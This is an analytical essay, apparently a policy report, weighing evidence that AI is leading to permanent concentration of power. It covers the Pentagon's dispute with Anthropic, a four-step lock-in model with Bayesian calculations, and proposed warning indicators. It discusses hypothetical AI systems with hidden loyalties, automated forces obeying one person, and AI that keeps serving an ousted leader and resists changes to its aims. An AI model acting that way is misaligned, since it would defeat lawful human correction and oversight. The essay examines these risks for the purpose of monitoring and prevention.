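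Both episodes also increased the power of the executive branch. Congress had not voted for a system of release approvals, and Hegseth had no legal authority for his boycott. An effective check on companies can therefore concentrate power in the state, especially when the same officials write the rule, apply it and keep it secret.

Stead and Hobbs call the Anthropic dispute a "warning shot" for extreme concentration of power. The demand for "all lawful uses" is consistent with a leader wanting AI soldiers and officials that never refuse, but an army with no such plans would also dislike a supplier's restrictions. A demand that Claude obey unlawful orders, or obey one person over the law, would have been much stronger evidence of such plans.

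Lin found that the government had punished a critic, though the appeals judges did not. Such punishment would be harder to explain as ordinary procurement. But Conner describes a government that has used federal power against many kinds of opponents, so its treatment of Anthropic may reflect weakening limits on this presidency more than anything specific to AI. The two are related, because a president who can already punish companies for refusing could more easily obtain obedient AI systems.

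The administration was also divided. In September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed Anthropic's exclusion despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026), even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Disagreements like these would be hard to find in a state where one group had already locked in its rule.

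### Few people can see how the government uses AI

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that existing checks on military, intelligence and police work are weak, and that AI could weaken them further. Developers are badly placed to help, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data about how officials use a model. Legislatures often lack the access or expertise to help. Replacing soldiers with AI could also rule out refusals like those in South Korea in 2024, when several commanders disobeyed orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought thinks they probably prevented something worse.

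The United States has few rules on military AI. A Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons, but a future secretary could cancel it. Nothing specifically regulates the military's use of general-purpose models such as Claude. Forethought suggests that the law should require agencies to log their use of AI and report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. It also suggests that developers train government models to refuse to help with a coup. Measures like these would address the main weakness of Anthropic's contract, which depended on a company that could not see what its customer was doing.

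Critics could fairly object that detailed logs of military operations would be valuable to foreign spies, and that a model that refuses too readily could fail when soldiers need it. Forethought accepts that some rules would slow the adoption of AI, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. The logs could stay inside classified systems as long as someone outside the chain of command could read them.

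### What contracts and court cases leave out

A contract's announced value is usually a ceiling, so the $200 million figures do not show how much the Pentagon spent. They also do not show which units used the models, or whether they used them for paperwork or for choosing targets. Press reports have linked Claude to the Venezuela raid and to targeting in the war with Iran, but the details are secret. A government could therefore come to depend heavily on one developer even if its published contracts were spread across several.

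Court cases reveal more because judges can make officials explain themselves. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably not have seen Michael's memo or his friendly email two days later. But cases come mostly from companies that refuse the Pentagon's terms, since those that accept have no reason to sue. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it did. Contracts that companies accept, such as OpenAI's, are therefore harder to judge. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed that contract's safeguards as "safety theater", but he runs a competitor, and outsiders can't tell whether he is right without reading the terms and seeing how the Pentagon applies them.

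The Washington judges decided only that the law allowed Hegseth to exclude Claude, without finding that Claude was unsafe or that excluding it was wise. Courts tend to defer to the military on such judgements, especially in wartime. Members of Congress with the right clearances could examine the contracts and the release framework without waiting for another company to say no.

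## Weighing the signals: evidence for lock-in, or only consistent with it?

Most of what outsiders can observe about AI and power today would probably look similar whether or not the world is heading for lock-in. For example, a few companies have most of the chips and customers, but that happens in many industries. The main exception is the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. How much any of this evidence should change someone's mind depends on which part of the lock-in argument it supports and whether it adds to what they already knew.

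### Four steps to lock-in

Most lock-in scenarios require four steps. First, resources such as chips, money and researchers concentrate in a few hands. Second, one holder gains a decisive lead, meaning AI so much better than everyone else's that rivals can't stop whatever the leader does with it. Third, the leader turns this lead into political control. Fourth, that control lasts. Stead and Hobbs cover the first two steps with a single component, the acquisition of power, but the evidence for each is so different that it helps to separate them.

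The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(\text{lock-in})=P(R)\times P(L\mid R)\times P(C\mid R,L)\times P(D\mid R,L,C)$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that lock-in requires four steps: concentrated resources (90% likely), a decisive lead for one developer (40%), political control (40%) and durability (70%), with each probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying them gives about a 10% chance of lock-in. Becoming certain that resources had concentrated would raise that only to about 11%, because that step was already likely. Also becoming certain that one developer had a decisive lead would raise it to 28%.

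This kind of calculation can mislead. Splitting a claim into more and more steps makes it look improbable, especially if one forgets that each step makes the next more likely. Some routes to lock-in also skip a step. For example, a government that already rules without serious rivals at home might need AI only to stay in power.

| Step | What people have observed | How good the evidence is | What is missing |
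|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated resources | Five companies own about 71% of tracked AI compute; three developers receive 95% of business spending on model APIs | Plentiful, from several methods | How owners divide their chips internally |
| Decisive lead | Open models trail the best public ones by months; Anthropic's progress has sped up | Good for public models, thin for internal ones | A comparison of different developers' internal models |
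| Political control | Police AI dampens flare-ups of unrest in China; US officials made Anthropic withdraw two models | Many cases, few causal studies | Any ruler or executive who no longer needs people who could refuse orders |
| Durability | Courts, voters, staff and rival states still undo some concentrations of power | Almost no direct evidence | Any AI-run institution that has resisted an attempt to change it |

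The evidence gets thinner towards the bottom of the table, partly because the later steps haven't happened and partly because loyalty is harder to measure than the number of chips.

Evidence for different steps also has to concern the same company or government before it supports a single path. Google and Amazon own enormous numbers of chips but have no police force. The Chinese government has an extensive surveillance system, but Chinese companies own only slightly more than 5% of the world's AI compute. Neither the American companies nor the Chinese government has both the chips and the surveillance. The US government comes closest to combining the steps, because it can take a leading model off the market and also runs large surveillance systems. But it doesn't own the leading developers, judges still rule against it, and its leaders face elections.

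### From 10% to 11%

We can picture a likelihood ratio for a future event by imagining 1,000 possible futures that all start from about 2020. If 100 of them end in lock-in by a small group and 900 don't, the prior odds of lock-in are 1 to 9. All the numbers in this example are illustrations, not estimates.

Now suppose that a few companies own most AI compute by 2026 in 95% of the futures that end in lock-in, and in 85% of the rest. Compute is then concentrated in 95 lock-in futures and 765 others. Someone who observes concentrated compute is in one of these 860 futures, of which 95, or about 11%, end in lock-in. The observation fits lock-in well but raises its probability by only about one percentage point.

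Weak signals can add up. Four signals that each have a ratio of 1.5 multiply the odds by about five if they are independent:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times1.5^4\approx0.56$$

Odds of 0.56 correspond to a probability of 36%, so four unimpressive facts would have more than tripled the original probability. Much of the case for taking present trends seriously relies on accumulating weak evidence in this way, usually without calculating the combined effect.

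But suppose that one cause, such as the investment boom, produces all four signals. Investors put more money into AI, so the largest companies buy more chips, the leading developers gain customers, cloud providers sign large contracts, and founders can demand extra votes because investors are so eager to buy shares. Someone who knew about the boom could have predicted all four signals, so they count as one, with a ratio of 1.5, and the probability rises to about 14%.

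Reality is probably somewhere in between. The ratio for a second signal should compare how probable that signal is under each hypothesis, given that the first has already appeared. If the first signal has a ratio of 1.5 and each of the other three has a ratio of only 1.1, the probability reaches about 18%.

Chip ownership, API spending and the deals between AI companies all depend heavily on the AI boom, so each adds little evidence to the others. The Chinese police contracts in *AI-tocracy* date from 2013 to 2019, before the boom, so they don't depend on it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had its own political causes, but it would hardly have mattered if the boom had not made Anthropic important.

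Signals that point away from lock-in belong in the same calculation. Suppose followers stay within months of the public frontier in 60% of the futures that end in lock-in and 80% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, which would bring the probability of lock-in back down from 14% to 11%. People who search for signs of concentration tend to leave such facts out, so their estimate rises with each sign they add.

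A single observation that is much more likely if lock-in is coming than if it isn't can raise the probability of lock-in more than all four weak signals together. A likelihood ratio of 10 raises it from 10% to about 53%. The acceleration at Anthropic is much weaker evidence. It is much more probable if AI progress is going to be very fast, but fast progress could also end with many countries and companies sharing the gains, or with AI systems that nobody controls. If the acceleration's likelihood ratio for lock-in by a small group were 2, it would raise the probability from 10% to 18%.

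### Have the early stages begun?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* states the alarming interpretation most strongly. On this view, AI gives companies advantages in data and computing power that compound, so competition disappears over time. Eventually people might be unable to take part in society without using AI systems that a handful of corporations control. Governments would gain similar compounding advantages from surveillance and automated administration.

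Political economy offers some support. Akimitsu cites a 2008 model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which elites respond to changes in formal institutions by investing in informal power. A new law or a newly elected government may then change less than voters expect. If AI companies did the same, their market position could outlast the reforms meant to reduce it.

If advantages compound, the leaders' combined share should grow, and so far it has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together went from 69% of business spending on model APIs in 2023 to 95% in 2026. The same companies should also stay ahead, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Although the three have gained share from outsiders, they have also taken it from each other. OpenAI lost its lead, and Google lost more than half of its share in about a year.

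AI might strengthen these advantages later. A commenter on Hadshar's forum post *New 80k problem profile* cited Wei Dai's argument that artificial general intelligence would greatly increase economies of scale. The difficulty of coordinating many people partly holds back large organisations, and copies of one AI system might not have that problem. Hadshar is unsure, because a variety of specialised systems might be more inventive and copies of one system would share its weaknesses. She also thinks the effect would put one country in charge only if its AI were much better than other countries'. So this argument also depends on the second step, a decisive lead.

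The early stages of lock-in may well have begun, in the sense that a future with lock-in would have passed through something like the present, but so would most futures without it.

### What ordinary industries do

A simpler account treats AI as an industry with high fixed costs, in a world where governments like to surveil people. *The Life-cycle of Concentrated Industries* (Beraja and Buera, 2026) models the industrial half of this account mathematically. Martin Beraja also worked on the Chinese surveillance study, *AI-tocracy*. In the model, a new technology attracts many small companies, and from time to time one of them learns to produce cheaply on a large scale. As the number of large companies grows, the small ones leave the market, and a few large ones remain.

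A small company may enter even though it loses money, because it might become one of the winners. Take the simple case in which no rival's progress changes the prize while it waits. If it makes a yearly profit of $\pi$ while small, has a yearly rate $\lambda$ of becoming large, and would then be worth $W$, its value at an interest rate $r$ is

$$V=\frac{\pi+\lambda W}{r+\lambda}$$

For example, a start-up might lose $1 million a year, have a yearly breakthrough rate of 10% and be worth $20 million if it became a large company. At an interest rate of 5%, it is worth about $6.7 million now. Once several rivals have become large, success might be worth only $8 million. The start-up's value is then about minus $1.3 million, so it closes. This shakeout can happen without anyone planning it or seeking political power.

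The American car industry went through this sequence. Many companies entered over about two decades, most then left, and the industry was concentrated by the Second World War. Beraja and Buera also give televisions and penicillin as examples. Among digital products, Windows reached about 90% of the market for personal computer operating systems roughly a decade after such systems appeared, and Google overtook search engines that had started earlier.

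These cases form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest what to expect next. They show that a new industry can concentrate heavily without anyone gaining permanent rule over a country. We can't use them to estimate how often new industries concentrate, because economists picked them as examples of concentration.

Beraja and Buera also examine 155 digital and AI industries, using data on companies that have received venture capital. In almost all of them, the number of active companies had peaked only recently, so they may still be early in the cycle. In the median industry, large companies were 40 times the size of small ones, compared with 33 times for carmakers when their numbers peaked. The model links large differences in size to a race to take over most of the market.

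The size comparison is rough. It measures AI companies by employment and carmakers by sales, and the employment data group companies with 300 and 9,000 employees in the same band. The category for deep learning and machine learning is also much broader than the few developers at the frontier. Beraja and Buera say their model is too stylised for precise estimates.

The political half of the ordinary account also has support. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that help governments behave in authoritarian ways. Features such as centralised data and weak oversight appear under different kinds of regime, and the systems need not be accurate or advanced. A police force's purchase of such a system is therefore weak evidence of where its country is heading.

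Except for the acceleration at Anthropic, the two halves of the ordinary account together explain most of the record through processes that were familiar before AI. But this account is partly compatible with lock-in, since most lock-in scenarios start with ordinary economic concentration. If both accounts predict the same chip shares, those shares don't support the reassuring account over lock-in.

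### Does AI belong with cars and search engines?

AI systems already help to build their successors, which cars never did. If this feedback becomes strong enough, a small lead could grow in a way not seen in Beraja and Buera's examples. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers who enforce the law against companies, whereas a government that depended on a dominant carmaker for its lorries could still send human inspectors to the factory.

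Other differences make AI less likely to stay concentrated. A rival can download an open-weight model in a day, and a developer can imitate a method much faster than a carmaker can build a plant. The OECD's count of language-model developers was still rising in April 2026, so the shakeout may not have come yet, even though a few companies already take most of the money.

The model can't show how long concentration lasts, because Beraja and Buera assume that large companies never leave the industry. Under that assumption, an industry that becomes concentrated stays concentrated forever. The assumption is convenient for studying subsidies, but it doesn't always hold in real industries. American carmakers, for example, dominated their home market after World War II but later lost much of it to Japanese companies.

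Beraja and Buera's policy advice also depends on whether a government can make a believable commitment. They find that when companies enter mainly in the hope of taking over the market, the government can wait and see, as long as it commits to doing whatever is needed if the industry becomes too concentrated. If it can't do so believably, it has to support small companies earlier. In one version of the model, the first large company can drive out all the others. The government must then be ready to intervene as soon as that company appears, though the threat alone may be enough to stop it.

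This advice to wait assumes that governments will still be able to intervene later. That was a safe assumption for cars and search engines, but it fails in a lock-in scenario. The advice is therefore only as good as the reasons for thinking that AI will leave governments in charge. The export controls on Anthropic's models are one such reason, at least for now.

### Opportunity without intent or permanence

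A third view is that AI is creating new opportunities to seize power, but that the record doesn't show anyone using them to do so or making the result permanent. This view applies Sienicki and Sienicki's standard that any claim of permanence should explain why correction fails. They also don't assume that wider access to AI is safe, since it may make dangerous uses harder to monitor.

The present signs seem only consistent with lock-in. Company documents show that a few founders could resist their shareholders, but not what those founders would do with advanced AI. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic shows that he was willing to punish a company for refusing his terms, but that is far from a plan to rule without elections. No regime yet has the kind of AI workforce that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes, which a regime could keep loyal by continually replacing it with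 fresh copies of a saved model.

But the lack of visible intent offers limited reassurance, because people planning a coup would hide it and some scenarios need no plan. Hadshar reports that some researchers worry mainly about a company's chief executive or a head of state deliberately taking power, while others expect economic forces to empower a few people who never aimed for it. If the second group is right, looking for people who intend to take power would not reveal the danger.

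The evidence about permanence is stronger, because people can see whether attempts at correction succeed. Bangladeshis removed a government that had censored and watched them for years. Employees reversed a board's decision at OpenAI, and a federal judge set aside one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic. Rivalry between states, the check that Karnofsky thinks technology is least likely to remove, is as strong as ever. These facts show that power is not locked in now. They are much weaker evidence about a time when AI might do the work of the employees, judges and soldiers involved.

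Hadshar also gives reasons power might stay distributed by default. AI's abilities might level off, or automated research might speed progress up only a little. People with power today, including voters and the press, will try hard to keep it. Someone tempted to seize power might hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them. METR's findings have weakened the argument about automated research, but the other reasons remain open questions.

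### What if proof comes too late?

People who think we are already on the path to lock-in reply to demands for better evidence that by the time a developer has a decisive lead, or one person commands an army of robots, it may be too late to do anything. This is a serious point about when to act, but it doesn't make lock-in any more probable.

A small calculation shows how the two questions separate. Suppose that lock-in has a probability of 10% and would do 100 units of harm. A precaution costs 2 units and would halve the harm if people took it in time. Taking it now gives an expected loss of

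$$2+0.10\times50=7$$

The alternative is to wait and take the precaution only after a clear warning. Let $q$ be the chance that, if lock-in is coming, the warning arrives early enough. The expected loss from waiting is

$$0.10\times\left[q\times52+(1-q)\times100\right]=10-4.8q$$

Waiting is better if $q$ is above about 63%, and acting now is better if it is below. The probability of lock-in is 10% throughout. (The sum leaves out false alarms, which would make waiting somewhat less attractive.)

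Beraja and Buera's advice to wait is reasonable for an industry where $q$ is close to 1, because a government can see concentration coming and still break up the companies. For secret loyalties, $q$ might be close to 0, which is a reason to audit models now even if nobody has found a secret loyalty in a deployed system.

The precaution can also do harm. Hadshar warns that giving the government more control over AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to undo and unlikely to give anyone new powers, such as publishing the rules for government access to new models.

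### What 272 experts think

If the data can't settle the matter, we can ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers.

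One of the risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The experts who rated it gave an average probability of 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. With practical, affordable countermeasures, the average was 11%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included this one, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

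The 18% probability covers more than lock-in. Saeri and colleagues counted any of ten kinds of damage as catastrophic harm, including "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion. An expert who expected AI companies to cause a stock-market crash could have given a high number without expecting anyone to seize power. If political outcomes made up a third of the 18%, the relevant figure would be 6%, but the survey doesn't show the real proportion.

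The numbers may be too high. People rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 80 of them claimed expertise in this one. Those who choose to study a danger are often more worried about it than other people are. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do, and that this risk has no historical base rates.

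The experts' opinions also depend partly on the same data. One expert reasoned from the claim that the ten largest companies made up 38% of the S&P 500 index of American shares, up roughly fourfold in five years. That share reflects the same boom as the figures for chips and revenue. Someone who started from the experts' estimate and raised it because a few companies own most AI chips would count part of the evidence twice. The experts also saw each other's answers, so 80 similar opinions are much weaker evidence than 80 separate measurements.

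The survey provides a rough prior. It shows that people who know the field don't think serious harm from concentrated power is far-fetched, and that they expect ordinary countermeasures to leave much of the risk. The last round ended before the Pentagon dispute and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it would be reasonable to update the estimate on those two events, whether one thinks they raise or lower it.

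### Could a single index keep track?

The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would measure how AI shifts power among technology companies, governments, universities and the public. Its designers follow the political scientist Robert Dahl in treating power as a relationship between two parties. For each pair, the index would record what resources one side has, how it can use them, which of the other side's actions it can influence and by how much, and what each side gives up by pressing or complying. An expert panel would choose the indicators, again using a variant of the Delphi method.

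Describing power in pairs improves on counting chips because it would show that the US government can overrule Anthropic while depending on companies like it for military AI. But combining the pairs into a single number could mislead. If the four steps to lock-in were each scored from 0 to 100 and averaged, a rise from 70 to 90 in the score for concentrated resources alone would raise the average by 5 points, although the missing steps would be as far away as before. The designers warn that the different dimensions may not be comparable, so the separate profiles would probably be more useful than the total.

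Indicators can also make helpful uses of AI look harmful. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that measures of AI adoption don't distinguish between uses that give people more power and uses that take it away. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may be more capable than before. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job.

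Long-running measures of democracy already exist for the third step, political control. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes one set, which tracks democratic trends in countries, regions and the world. A sharp decline in a country with a leading AI developer would be alarming, but it would not by itself show whether AI was the cause, because many governments have become less democratic without AI.

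### Observations that would move the odds

The observations below would be much more likely if AI were leading to lock-in than if it were leading only to ordinary concentration of power or repression. The thresholds are judgements, and all are well beyond what anyone has publicly documented.

| Observation | Threshold | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| One developer pulls far ahead | Its best model, released or not, is at least 12 months ahead of every rival's, and the lead is longer a year later | Independent tests of internal models at all the leading developers |
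| Leaders keep a capability that they could profitably and safely sell | They use it for 12 months after outside testers have judged it safe to release | Test reports, developers' risk reports and disclosures by employees |
| One AI company dominates the world economy | Its annual revenue exceeds 5% of world output | Audited company accounts and national statistics |
| Automated forces obey one person | One battalion-sized unit can use force without anyone below the commander being able to refuse | Procurement records, command rules and inquiries by legislators |
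| A widely used AI system has a hidden loyalty | Two separate audit teams confirm one case in a system that a government uses | Audits with access to the model's weights and training data |
| AI systems keep serving a leader who has lawfully lost office | The new leaders still can't change the systems' aims a year after trying | Court records, public auditors and system logs |

The revenue threshold is high because, as Hadshar notes, no company today earns even 1% of world output. But a company could pass 1% just by being extremely successful at ordinary business.

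Several of these data sources barely exist. Nobody has published tests that compare companies' internal models, and armies seldom reveal who can countermand a weapon. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that governments and other organisations track how many of the parties whose agreement is needed for major decisions are still human. They also recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people, which requires keeping staff who know how to make them. Regular tests could reveal a problem with the last observation in the table before a leader had to be removed.

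The list can also lower the odds of lock-in. Suppose that AI systems take over most AI research, and that two years later independent tests find the three best developers within six months of one another. Suppose also that a long lead would have appeared by then in 70% of the futures that end in lock-in and in 20% of the others. The absence of a long lead then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 divided by 0.8, or about 0.38, which would lower a 10% probability of lock-in to about 4%.
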